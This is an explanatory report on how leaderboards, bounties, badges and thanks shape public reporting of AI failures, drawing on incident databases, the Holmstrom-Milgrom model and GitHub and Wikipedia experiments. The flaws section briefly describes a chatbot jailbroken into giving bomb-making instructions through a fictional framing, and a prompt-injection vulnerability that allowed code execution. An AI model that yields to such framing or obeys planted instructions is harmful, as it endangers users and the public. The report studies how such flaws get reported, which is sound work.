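# How leaderboards, bounties and recognition affect public reporting of AI failures

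## How public reports of AI failures are collected and judged

Public reporting of AI failures is the practice of gathering accounts of what AI systems have done wrong from people who did not build them. Non-profits, AI developers, security programmes and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, all collect such reports. The practice borrows from aviation, where authorities log accidents and near misses, and from software, where companies accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. The European Union's AI Act provides for mandatory reports of serious incidents, but most reporting still happens through voluntary initiatives, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). To give volunteers a reason to report, some projects offer a public ranking, named credit or money. These rewards may increase the number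 of reports without making them more accurate, novel or typical of the failures that occur.

### Incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the event would normally not have counted as an incident in the AI Incident Database, the public archive that Atherton and McGregor edit. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether each claim is true. If a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer, the event qualifies as near harm because the help came from outside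 the system. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify, because it has worked as designed.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw therefore doesn't have to cause harm. For example, a chatbot that writes out bomb-making instructions when the user frames the request as a scene in a novel has a flaw, even if nobody ever builds a bomb.

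A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could exploit. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* lists one in the tool GPT Academic that could let an outsider run code on the machine through prompt injection, which is planted text that a model treats as an instruction. If an attacker uses such a weakness against a real target and causes harm, an incident has also occurred.

Projects classify AI failures differently, so nobody can simply add their totals together. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events that caused harm and uses "hazard" for events that plausibly could have, while the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. AVID, a database of failures in general-purpose AI, uses "report" for a single occurrence and "vulnerability" for a recurring failure mode. It has stopped adding vulnerabilities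 for now because, Majumdar writes, the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

### From a failure to a published record

The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit events even when they doubt that the events qualify. A reader might, for example, submit a local newspaper story about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a case that Atherton and McGregor use to illustrate their rules. Many failures are noticed but never formally reported. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know of the reporting channels run by the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and that many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) end up on social media instead.

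A reader who decides to report a press story mostly copies out the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. Reporting a chatbot's failure first-hand takes more work. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and from where to fix a flaw, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Longer forms would help the recipient but discourage people from reporting. Majumdar recalls that almost all of AVID's early submitters found its long form a chore.

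The next step is triage, the first check of whether a report is valid, new and important enough to pursue. Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether there is a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. The blocked ambulance meets these criteria, but thousands of complaints that a chatbot was offline would not, unless the outage had a serious consequence.

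Next, the editor searches the existing records for the same event. If a regulator later investigates the blocked ambulance, the editor adds its notice to the existing record as another report rather than creating a second incident. A separate obstruction by the same system, with a similar cause and harm, would be what the database calls a variant. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that this matching is hard because a widely used system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and published accounts often lack the technical detail needed to tell these failures apart.

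Before publication, the editor writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, then goes through a twelve-point checklist. Others use the finished records. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press-reported cases into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts among them. 0DIN, a bounty programme backed by Firefox maker Mozilla, turns validated submissions into test material for its security customers.

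Rewards affect the early steps of this sequence, when someone looks for a failure, decides to report it and chooses how carefully to write it up. Any extra reports create more work later, in triage and matching, usually for other people.

### Who does the checking

Some collections, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, index press reports. AIAAIC is an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies that began in 2019. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) described databases of this type as dependent on volunteers and private donations. At AIAAIC, an editorial team took each submission through six steps (detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve, publish). The AI Incident Database names only two people as incident editors.

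These editors' work takes time and judgement. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, Paeth and colleagues found no clear date when the harm began or ended, and no easy way to decide whether the scandal was one incident or a separate incident for every family. Some facts are unavailable, such as how the system was configured on the day it failed.

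The OECD uses language models for this work. As of September 2025, a small OpenAI model discarded news events that seemed unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one re-sorted the rest. A third wrote the summaries and grouped related events. The system processed about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD reports that this yielded around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. Automation makes it easier to sort so many events, but the OECD does not verify the articles. An entry in any of these press-based collections therefore shows that a published source alleged a failure but does not confirm it.

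Channels for first-hand reports, such as developers' own forms, AVID and 0DIN, let the checker try to reproduce the failure. Staff at 0DIN aim to validate a submission within two weeks, and they tell researchers when the load is heavy. They also suggest sending a short abstract first, and reply within three business days on whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might earn, so that neither side spends time on a full write-up of an unwanted finding. Longpre and colleagues built another channel, FLARE-AI, to send a single submission to several receivers. One is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software vulnerabilities. Its specialists review what arrives, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In all these channels, a worthless report can take as much of an expert's time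 as a good one, because the expert may have to try to reproduce the failure before ruling it out. AVID relies partly on checking done by others, since many of the 277 reports in its recent relaunch came from automated scanning tools and existing vulnerability lists.

The remaining kind is the timed contest, which runs for a fixed period with a target and scoring rule that the organiser sets in advance. Judges, or a program that applies the rule, then decide which entries count. Much of the effort of checking therefore goes into writing a reliable rule before the first entry arrives. OpenAI's private bounty campaigns come close to this format. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company runs them periodically on specific types of harm, such as biological-risk content in particular models.

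### The rewards now on offer

Gamification means using points, rankings, badges, prizes or similar devices to motivate people outside a game. AI reporting projects use three main devices. A leaderboard publicly ranks contributors by a counted score. A symbolic award is recognition with no cash value, such as a badge or a named credit. A bounty is a payment for each report that the receiving organisation accepts.

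The AI Incident Database still ranks its top submitters on its *Apps and Summaries* page and thanks large contributors by name, but it pays nothing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), using data from May 2024, lists "None" under incentives for both this database and AIAAIC. The OECD monitor was still developing a route for public submissions in September 2025, so it had no reporters to reward. Majumdar's account of the new AVID also mentions no reward.

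0DIN pays researchers from $500 to $15,000, depending mainly on severity. It credits them in the published advisory unless they prefer anonymity, and lets them appear on a leaderboard. Its *AI Bug Bounty* page has two rankings, one by number of submissions and one by a "quality ratio" that it does not define.

Developers mostly offer cash, and only for certain kinds of problems. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak that only produces rude language earns nothing. Google pays up to $20,000 for security and abuse flaws in its AI products, and bonuses for report quality and novelty can raise that to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. It also asks for reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but takes these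 through the feedback button in each product and does not pay for them. Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for such content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

### Precision, coverage and representativeness

The number of reports is easy to publish but is a poor measure of their quality. Three other measures are more useful. Precision is the share of submitted reports that prove valid. Coverage is the share of existing failures that have been reported. Representativeness is how closely the mix of reported failures matches the mix of all failures.

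An imaginary chatbot has 100 distinct failures in a month, 80 of them wrong advice and 20 of them jailbreaks. Before there is any reward for reporting, users send in 20 reports. Ten are valid, and each of these describes a different failure, eight of them wrong advice and two of them jailbreaks. The developer then introduces a reward, and the number of reports rises fivefold. The table shows two ways the next month might go.

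| | Before the reward | More of the same | A turn for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Valid reports | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Different failures described | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Coverage | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong advice as a share of reported failures (true share 80%) | 80% | 80% | 25% |

Under "more of the same", all 40 additional valid reports duplicate earlier ones, so the developer reads five times as much without learning anything new. Under "a turn for the worse", only jailbreaks earn the reward. Newcomers send in weak claims, and some people who used to report wrong advice switch to jailbreaks. The 20 valid reports describe two cases of wrong advice and six jailbreaks. All three measures fall, yet the developer could truthfully announce that the number of valid reports had doubled.

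Precision also depends on which reports a project counts as valid. If the developer rejected duplicates, precision under "more of the same" would be 10%, not 50%. The AI Incident Database counts a report as valid if its source documents a qualifying event, whereas 0DIN's staff have to confirm the weakness, so their precision figures would not be comparable.

A receiver can calculate precision from its own files. Measuring coverage requires an estimate of the failures that nobody reported, which is much harder to get, though other industries have managed it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. (They use "coverage" to mean the range of people whom a system invites to report.) The AI Incident Database has no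 comparable estimate of total failures, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat its counts as safety rates. Measuring representativeness is harder still because it requires an estimate of unreported failures for each type.

Not everyone who receives reports wants a representative sample. A security team might prefer six dangerous jailbreaks to eight pieces of bad advice. The reports in the worst column of the table could therefore be useful to that team, but they would badly mislead a regulator trying to learn what commonly goes wrong.

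### How much direct evidence exists

Searches found no experiment or before-and-after study of rewards in an AI incident database. Agarwal and Nene reason that without legal mandates or rewards, reporting depends on each person's own motivation and may therefore fall short. This is plausible, but they did not test it. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) also lists missing incentives among the known gaps in AI incident reporting, but it cites Agarwal and Nene, so it adds little independent support. Longpre and colleagues tried to increase reporting by making it easier, not by rewarding it, and left the effect on reporting rates to future work.

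SecurityWeek reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products by the time it launched its dedicated programme. This shows that people will submit flaws a company is willing to buy, but not how many of those flaws they would have reported for nothing, or what they would have looked for if the money had been offered elsewhere.

Existing data could provide better evidence. The AI Incident Database releases weekly snapshots of its contents, and its *Apps and Summaries* page now includes a daily calendar of submissions by contributor. A researcher who knew when the ranking first appeared could compare submissions before and after it. The comparison would be rough, because AI use and press interest have grown over the same years and the database's own staff submit many of the reports.

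Most of the usable evidence comes from related fields. Software bounties most closely resemble first-hand channels such as 0DIN, because in both a stranger submits a claim that an expert can try to reproduce. Citizen science, in which volunteers collect or classify data for researchers, and Wikipedia are closer to the databases built from press reports, where contributors are unpaid and editors often cannot verify the material they judge.

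## Leaderboards and points

A leaderboard turns reporting into a contest for a public score. It can attract people who would otherwise not report and change how existing reporters spend their time. The score has to be countable, and is usually the number of accepted reports. Much of what makes a report useful is harder to count, such as whether the reporter established when the harm began, identified the system, or found an event everyone else had missed.

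### What a count does to effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for employers. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers might also cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina was caught giving her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Older models gave the worker only one task, so they could predict how hard a teacher would work but not what the teacher would stop doing. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore gave the worker several tasks, some of which the employer could not measure.

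A volunteer who reports AI failures faces a similar choice. Suppose they have ten hours, in which they can file either 20 quick reports, each worth 1 unit of value to the people who use the database, or 2 investigated reports, each worth 20. The quick reports are worth 20 in total and the investigated ones 40, but a leaderboard that counts reports awards 20 points for the quick reports and 2 for the investigated ones. Anyone trying to climb the leaderboard will file quick reports, which makes the published count ten times higher but gives users half the value they could have had.

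Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best reward for a measured task when a second task cannot be measured:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here task 1 is quick filing and task 2 is investigation. The reward for each unit of quick filing is α₁. B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour on each task. The C terms describe how the reporter's burden, in time and tedium, rises with each kind of work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of investigation the reporter gives up for each extra hour of quick filing. In the denominator, r is the reporter's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the amount of error in the measurement.

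A reporter files quick reports until the reward for another hour no longer outweighs the effort. Investigation earns nothing, so the reporter investigates only for as long as the work is satisfying in itself. Raising the reward for quick reports therefore produces more of them and, if the two tasks compete for the same hours, less investigation. The organiser gains B₁ from each extra hour of quick reporting but loses B₂ for each hour of investigation it displaces. The best reward is the gain minus the loss, reduced to allow for measurement error. A count of accepted reports contains little error, so the formula's denominator is close to 1 and the best reward is close to the numerator.

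In the ten-hour example, quick filing produces 2 units of value an hour and investigation produces 4. If an extra hour of quick filing displaces only 15 minutes of investigation, the numerator is 2 − 1 = 1, and a modest reward makes sense. If it displaces half an hour, the numerator is zero and the organiser should not reward the count. If the reporter's ten hours are fixed, it displaces a full hour and the numerator is −2. The organiser would then do better to discourage quick reports, even though each one has some value.

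Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a more extreme result about a building contractor, who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without any care, and attention moves freely between the two, even a small bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect care completely. A fixed fee works better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it however the homeowner wants.

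Like the contractor on a fixed fee, unpaid reporters already do some work because they want to, and many would presumably follow editors' requests about what to look for. For example, in Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April, the AI Incident Database's lead editor asked for reports from sources in languages other than English. A volunteer who cares about rank has a reason to ignore that request if English-language stories are quicker to find.

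Holmstrom and Milgrom also found a possible remedy, which is for the employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the others to a different worker. Incident databases already do this to some extent, since volunteers submit links and editors do much of the research. Counting submissions then does less harm, provided the editors have time to deal with them. But the division is incomplete. In an interview published by the AI Incident Database, an editor explained that finding the date of the first harm and the developer of the system can take a long time, and that fuller submissions reduce this work.

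A leaderboard offers status rather than money, and people vary in how much they want it. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) cites a study of one platform where some users were eager to collect points, others were content with a moderate score and others had no interest. A leaderboard would neither motivate people who have no interest in points nor distort their work.

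### Why people far from the top may stop

A points system can reward every report equally. A leaderboard adds a prize based on finishing order, an arrangement economists call a rank-order tournament. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so an extra report affects the prize only if it changes someone's place.

Suppose two reporters compete for first place each month. Their totals depend partly on effort and partly on luck, such as whether a newsworthy failure happens in a city whose newspapers they read. Suppose also that luck makes the gap between them vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 reports. If they would otherwise be tied, one more report raises either reporter's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If one would otherwise be 20 reports ahead, one more report raises the other's chance by only about half a point. At a gap of 50, it makes practically no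 difference, so neither reporter has much reason to keep trying to win.

Rankings motivate people most when the contest is close. An all-time total works badly for this because early contributors build leads that newcomers cannot overcome. A monthly ranking resets everyone to zero, although people with more free time will still tend to win.

The prediction is weaker if people care about more than first place. Someone in fortieth place may want to overtake the person in thirty-ninth or beat their own record, which they can do with a full ranking but not with a list of the top three.

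### The AI Incident Database's ranking

The AI Incident Database's *About* page shows the top three entries in three rankings. The table gives the figures from a copy stored in July 2026 and from a copy of the Japanese version, *約*, stored in April.

| | Daniel Atherton | "Anonymous" | Khoa Lam |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incidents, April | 749 | 157 | 93 |
| New incidents, July | 902 | 156 | 93 |
| Reports added to existing incidents, April | 851 | 242 | 230 |
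| Reports added to existing incidents, July | 1,011 | 244 | 230 |
| Total report contributions, April | 3,139 | 991 | outside the top three |
| Total report contributions, July | 3,336 | 934 | 417 |

Atherton is the database's lead editor, and Lam is a former data editor. "Anonymous" combines people who submitted without giving their names. None of the three is an ordinary volunteer competing for public credit.

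Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July ends with incident number 1618, which gives a rough size for the database. The lead editor's 902 incidents in the new-incident ranking are about 56% of that number, and the top three entries together make up about 71%. Everyone else shares the remaining 467 or so, with no more than 93 each.

The comparison is rougher for individual reports because the available count of the collection is six months older than the July ranking. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) gives that count as over 5,000 reports in January. The top three entries in the total ranking add up to 4,687, which is probably most of the collection. It is unclear how the database calculates this ranking, because Atherton's new incidents and added reports come to 1,913, but his listed total is 3,336. Some entries also shrank between April and July, and a contributor listed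 only as "1", who was third in April with 587 reports, was no longer in the top three. The staff may have corrected or reassigned some of the credits.

Between the two copies, Atherton's count of new incidents rose by 153. Lam's did not change, and the anonymous count fell by one. The database added 148 incident numbers from May through July, a slightly different period, so Atherton, the lead editor, seems to account for nearly all the recent growth.

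These figures provide little evidence of how the ranking affects reporting. Atherton adds incidents because that is his job, and he would presumably do so without a medal beside his name. Some people report anonymously, without taking public credit, but the figures don't show how many more would report if there were no ranking. The totals are also compatible with volunteers lower down working hard to reach the top three, or losing interest after seeing a lead of several hundred incidents.

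The number of incidents the AI Incident Database adds each month depends heavily on how much material its editor processes, so a rise after a change to the leaderboard does not show that the change increased reporting. For example, in June 2026 the main menu on the database's *Contact and Follow* page still linked to the "Submission Leaderboard". By July the link had gone from the menu, although the ranking itself remained. The database added about 49 incidents a month from May through July. By mid-November its homepage showed incident 1828, which works out at about 60 a month since the end of July.

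The ranking also counts an incident found by searching the local press the same as a story copied from an international newspaper. For example, after seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton, the editor, searched the local press for earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 13 of the incidents added from May through July name Kosovo in their titles.

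The AI Incident Database's leaderboard ranks submitters and also the journalists and websites behind the reports, though most of those journalists presumably never tried to earn points. The database's About page thanks five large contributors, one of whom did some of the work as a paid contractor. It also names eight more people whose large collections are still waiting to be added. If that list is current, the database already has more material than its editors can process, and a ranking that attracted more submissions would add to the backlog.

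### What happened when GitHub removed its streak counters

GitHub, a website where programmers work together on software, provides better evidence because it removed two public scores without warning. Until May 2016, each developer's profile showed their current streak of consecutive days with a contribution and their longest streak. The scores did not rank developers, but people could compare them.

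Moldon and colleagues reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. They selected people with at least 100 commits (saved changes to code) and a known location, because they needed each person's time zone to tell when their day ended. They also tried to filter out bots and people with implausible timestamps.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
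| Average length of streaks over 14 days | nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of those streaks that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of all contributions made at weekends | 21.88% | 21.79% |

The first two rows compare streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017, and the other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after. Long streaks became much less common. Moldon and colleagues also found that streaks that began three weeks before the removal were longer on average than those that began three weeks after it.

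A developer could preserve a streak by making one small contribution before midnight. Towards the end of long streaks, more than 40% of days had only one contribution while the counters were visible, compared with roughly 36% afterwards. Some developers had apparently been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going. These single-contribution days are the closest parallel to quick reports, because a reporter with a public score to maintain could likewise submit a thin report.

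The evidence on weekend work is less convincing. Moldon and colleagues used a regression to estimate the immediate change in the weekend share of activity. Comparing one week on either side of the removal, they estimated a fall of about 10 percentage points. With three weeks on either side, the estimate was only 2.4 points, and over the full year the raw share barely moved. When they repeated the analysis with false removal dates, no earlier date produced so large a drop, but some dates in September and October produced similar ones. The change in weekend work may therefore have been brief, or partly due to something other than the removal.

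The researchers then looked at whether developers who followed each other on the site had copied one another. Before the removal, 38.6% of developers with a streak of at least 8 days were connected in this way to someone else with one. A year later the figure was 26.5%, though part of this fall would have happened anyway because streaks had become rarer. A measure of how strongly similar people cluster together barely changed for 8-day streaks (0.089 before and 0.091 after), but fell by about half for streaks of at least 32 days, from 0.045 to 0.021. This suggests that visible scores spread long streaks among friends, but there is much less evidence that they did so for short ones.

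Some developers kept up their streaks without the counters. More than 1,600 of the developers had copied a template for a challenge to write code on 100 consecutive days. Many abandoned their streaks immediately after the counters were removed, but others carried on to 100 days and stopped almost exactly there, so the goal seems to have been enough to motivate them without a public number.

The study had no comparison group that kept the counters, and some of the incentive remained because GitHub left a coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile. The results show that a visible counter can change when people work and how little they do on some days, but Moldon and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They thought contributions made only to save a streak were unlikely to be useful, which is reasonable but untested.

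### What rankings can add

There is a good case for rankings where too few people take part. Moldon and colleagues cite many observational and experimental studies in which users respond to game-like rewards, then return to their previous behaviour when the rewards disappear. Scores also help people set goals and see their progress. Some participants enjoy the game, though others may feel compelled to keep playing. A public record can also matter outside the project, because employers sometimes look at a programmer's GitHub profile before formal qualifications. A security researcher might value a place on 0DIN's leaderboard for the same reason.

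Quick reports may also lead to better ones. The editor interviewed by the AI Incident Database began by submitting reports and took on editing after learning more about the process. This person was attracted by the project's aim of learning from past harms, and nothing in the interview suggests that the ranking played a part. Still, someone who joined to score points could learn in the same way. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, if filing quick reports makes investigation easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward for quick filing goes up.

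Whether a ranking does more good than harm then depends on how many newcomers it attracts and how many experienced reporters it diverts from investigated reports to quick ones. In the ten-hour example, each diverted reporter reduces the database's value by 20 units, and each newcomer who files 20 quick reports adds 20. Ignoring the effort of checking reports, the ranking does more good than harm if it attracts more of these newcomers than it diverts experienced reporters.

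If checking each report takes editor time worth half a unit, the newcomer's 20 reports add only 10 units, while the experienced reporter's switch removes 29. The database then needs about three newcomers to make up for each person who switches. If checking a report takes a full unit, the newcomers add nothing. A ranking by count therefore suits a young project with few reports and editors who have spare time much better than it suits a project with a long queue.

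Some potential reporters will not respond to points. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that the AI Incident Database's founders hoped companies and governments would share their own incident records, but that this has not happened on the scale they wanted. Companies often know most about why their systems failed, but a written record of harm could help someone sue them, and a place on a leaderboard does not reduce that risk.

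## Badges, awards and named credit

A leaderboard has only a few places near the top, but a project can give other kinds of recognition to as many reporters as it likes. A surprise award goes to someone who did the work without knowing it could earn anything. A threshold badge goes to anyone who reaches a published target, such as 50 accepted reports. Named credit puts the reporter's name on each report the project publishes.

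### What people know in advance

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) distinguishes rewards promised in advance from discretionary rewards, which the giver decides on afterwards. Promised rewards usually need a rule for earning them and a way to measure progress. Because discretionary rewards need neither, editors can give them for work that is hard to count, such as finding out when a harm began.

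The reporter in the ten-hour example needs half an hour for a quick report and five hours for an investigated one. A surprise award gives this person no reason to prefer quick reports, but a badge for 50 accepted reports does. A reporter who already has 40 could earn the badge with 5 more hours of quick reports or 50 more hours of investigated ones. Named credit also encourages quick reports, because every accepted report carries the reporter's name, but the effect is weaker. Readers can see what is in each report, and ten thin ones may do less for a researcher's reputation than one that exposes a serious flaw.

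Surprise awards only reach people who have already reported something, so they may bring those people back but cannot persuade anyone to send a first report. This matters because someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may only ever have one failure to report. The surprise also wears off. If a project publishes its winners every month, regular contributors will start to guess what the judges like.

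### Barnstars for busy Wikipedia editors

The best experiments on symbolic awards come from Wikipedia, where editors can give each other a barnstar, a small picture posted on the recipient's user page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) ranked 144,120 recently active editors of the English-language site by total edits and kept the top 1%. After removing anyone who had administrative powers or already had a barnstar, they picked 200 people at random, gave barnstars to 100 of them and followed all 200 for 90 days.

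The experiment compared each person's article edits with their own total for the 30 days before it began. By this measure, the median award recipient did 60% more than the median editor in the control group. Five recipients stopped editing, compared with 14 people in the control group.

Recipients and the control group both slowed down, as unusually busy people often do, but the barnstar made the slowdown smaller, and the 60% measures that difference. The published medians are 2.94 times the earlier month's edits for recipients and 2.21 times for the control group, which differ by only 33%. The 60% makes sense if both medians include the earlier month itself, because subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, and 1.94 is 60% more than 1.21. On this reading, recipients did about two months' worth of editing in three months, while the control group did little more than one month's worth.

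Twelve barnstar recipients also later got at least one more from another editor, compared with two people in the control group. Those twelve had not been more productive than the other recipients, so the first award seems to have raised their standing, not their output. Global Voices' *Kittens, Baklava, and Bubble Tea* (2019) makes the related point that appreciation can create exclusive groups as well as draw more people in. An AI reporting project that lets contributors give each other awards could repeatedly honour the same few people.

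In 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt published results for less active editors too. They compared 200 editors from the most active 1%, 200 from the 96th to 99th percentiles and 200 from the 91st to 95th. Barnstars increased work only in the top 1%. In the two lower groups, recipients were more likely to stop contributing than editors who received nothing, even though everyone in these groups was more active than about nine in ten editors.

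This finding is weaker than it appears. To study who stopped editing, Restivo and van de Rijt left out everyone who made no edits after the award date, because those people might never have seen the barnstar. This excluded 67 of the 200 editors in the lowest group. If a barnstar affects who comes back, the remaining recipients are no longer comparable with the remaining control group. The result for the top 1% appears to come from the 2012 sample, since 19 of the 200 editors made no further edits in both cases, so it is not a second confirmation.

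Neither paper measured the quality of the edits, but Restivo and van de Rijt cite research showing that people who contribute to Wikipedia only once often add its most reliable material. The editors who respond most to barnstars may therefore not be the most accurate.

### An award for newcomers

Gallus ran a larger experiment on newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Working with respected editors, Gallus created an award called "Edelweiss with Star" and gave it an official page on the site's Swiss portal. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, a script narrowed about 3,000 new editors to roughly 500 who had made at least two edits, five or more days apart, and had not been blocked. The project then checked these accounts one by one to remove vandals, advertisers and duplicates, and required at least one surviving contribution to an article. It chose 150 of the remaining 370 or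 so at random for the award.

The award page listed the winners' usernames and stated only one condition, a first contribution in the previous month. It did not mention the random draw. The table compares the 1,617 recipients with 2,390 newcomers who passed the same checks but received no award.

| Share of newcomers active after the award date | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity, first month | 42% | 35% |
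| Editing articles, first month | 36% | 32% |
| Using discussion pages, first month | 19% | 13% |
| Any activity, first quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Any activity, second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Any activity, fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Any activity, fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

Every difference except the one in the fifth quarter is statistically significant. Some recipients came back partly to say thank you, but the gap in the first month was still 5 percentage points when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and the editors' own pages. Recipients were also more likely to help with policy and administration (8% against 6%), which Gallus takes as a sign that they had begun to see themselves as members of the community. Similar help would be useful to an incident database, which needs people to check reports as well as submit them.

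At these rates, it takes about 14 awards to keep one extra newcomer active in the following month, and about 33 to keep one active in the fourth quarter. Somebody had to check about 500 accounts a month before sending the award, though the picture itself was free and Gallus describes the award as costless. An AI incident database would presumably have far fewer newcomers to check, but its editors would have to check them while other reports were waiting.

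Gallus measured whether people stayed rather than the quality of their work, and deliberately avoided comparing numbers of edits. One editor may post a whole article in a single edit, while another corrects five small mistakes and saves after each one. German Wikipedia asks people to preview their changes and save them together, so an award that made newcomers more conscientious could reduce their edit count. The barnstar experiments also have this problem, because they used the number of edits as their main outcome. Counts of AI reports have the same weakness, since five rewrites of one news story can add five reports to a database while the original investigation adds one.

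The German result seems to conflict with the 2014 finding that barnstars drove less active editors away. For newcomers, the German experiment deserves more weight because it was much larger and counted people who never came back, whom the 2014 study left out. The awards also differed. The German award came from a committee with a public page, which may impress a newcomer more than a message from a stranger.

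Gallus nevertheless warns against relying too much on one surprising experiment, and calculates how far a significant result should change a reader's mind. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that such awards work should raise that to about 51%, and one who started at 20% should raise it to about 83%. More experiments would settle the question faster than further analysis of this one, but they are rare. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes researchers who found that, apart from the German award, only two proposed ways of attracting and keeping newcomers had been tested in controlled experiments.

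### Private thanks

A thank-you message takes less effort than an award and seems to have less effect. Wikipedia has a button that lets one user privately thank another for a particular edit. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues at Cornell University tested it on 15,558 editors of the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias. They showed experienced volunteers the edits of about half of these editors, and the volunteers decided whether to thank them.

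Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn’t just for Turkey Day* (2020) reports that thanking Wikipedia editors raised the share still active after two weeks by 2 percentage points on average. On the Arabic Wikipedia, for example, the share rose from 11% to 13%. Thanked editors also sent 43% more thanks to others. The researchers found no effect on how long people spent editing over six weeks, and thought that any effect they had missed was very probably less than three minutes a week. They did not test whether people's later edits were better.

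An earlier study found that thanks strongly increased short-term activity, but *Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2020) points out that the study relied on correlations instead of random assignment. Busy editors make more edits that someone might thank them for, so a simple comparison can make their existing enthusiasm look like an effect of the thanks. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI reports, because credited reporters will probably be more active than uncredited ones whether or not credit motivates anybody.

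The Cornell team also tested whether sending thanks benefits the sender. They asked some experienced editors to thank four contributors and others to continue their routine work. Sending thanks had no detectable effect on how positive editors felt about their contributions or on how much they later supported others. Editors who spent more time watching for vandalism, which resembles triage, reported feeling more drained than others but also more positive about their work. Incident editors may feel the same way about their work, and writing thank-you notes is unlikely to change that much.

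Volunteers can also reject a reward scheme. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University planned to study how rewards for particular roles affect Wikipedia editors, but withdrew the project in early 2019 after editors on the English-language site objected. The German award and the Cornell experiments went ahead with help from the communities involved. A reporting project that wants to introduce awards would be wise to ask its regular contributors first.

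### Badges with a published target

A promised award can change behaviour before anyone wins it. Gallus cites a field experiment by Lacetera and Macis in which the promise of a medal encouraged people to give blood, but only if the medals were awarded publicly. Blood donation suits this kind of reward because one donation is roughly as useful as another. Reports of AI failures vary far more in usefulness, so a badge for filing a given number of them can reward people for less useful reports.

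The effect of a target also depends on how close someone is to it. If a badge requires 50 accepted reports, a person with 45 has a strong reason to hurry, a person with 5 may think the badge is out of reach, and a person with 51 has nothing left to earn. The GitHub developers who stopped writing code after almost exactly 100 days roughly fit this pattern, although they were pursuing a personal challenge, not a badge. A project can add badges at 100 and 200 reports to keep people going, but each one would also encourage them to choose quick reports over investigations.

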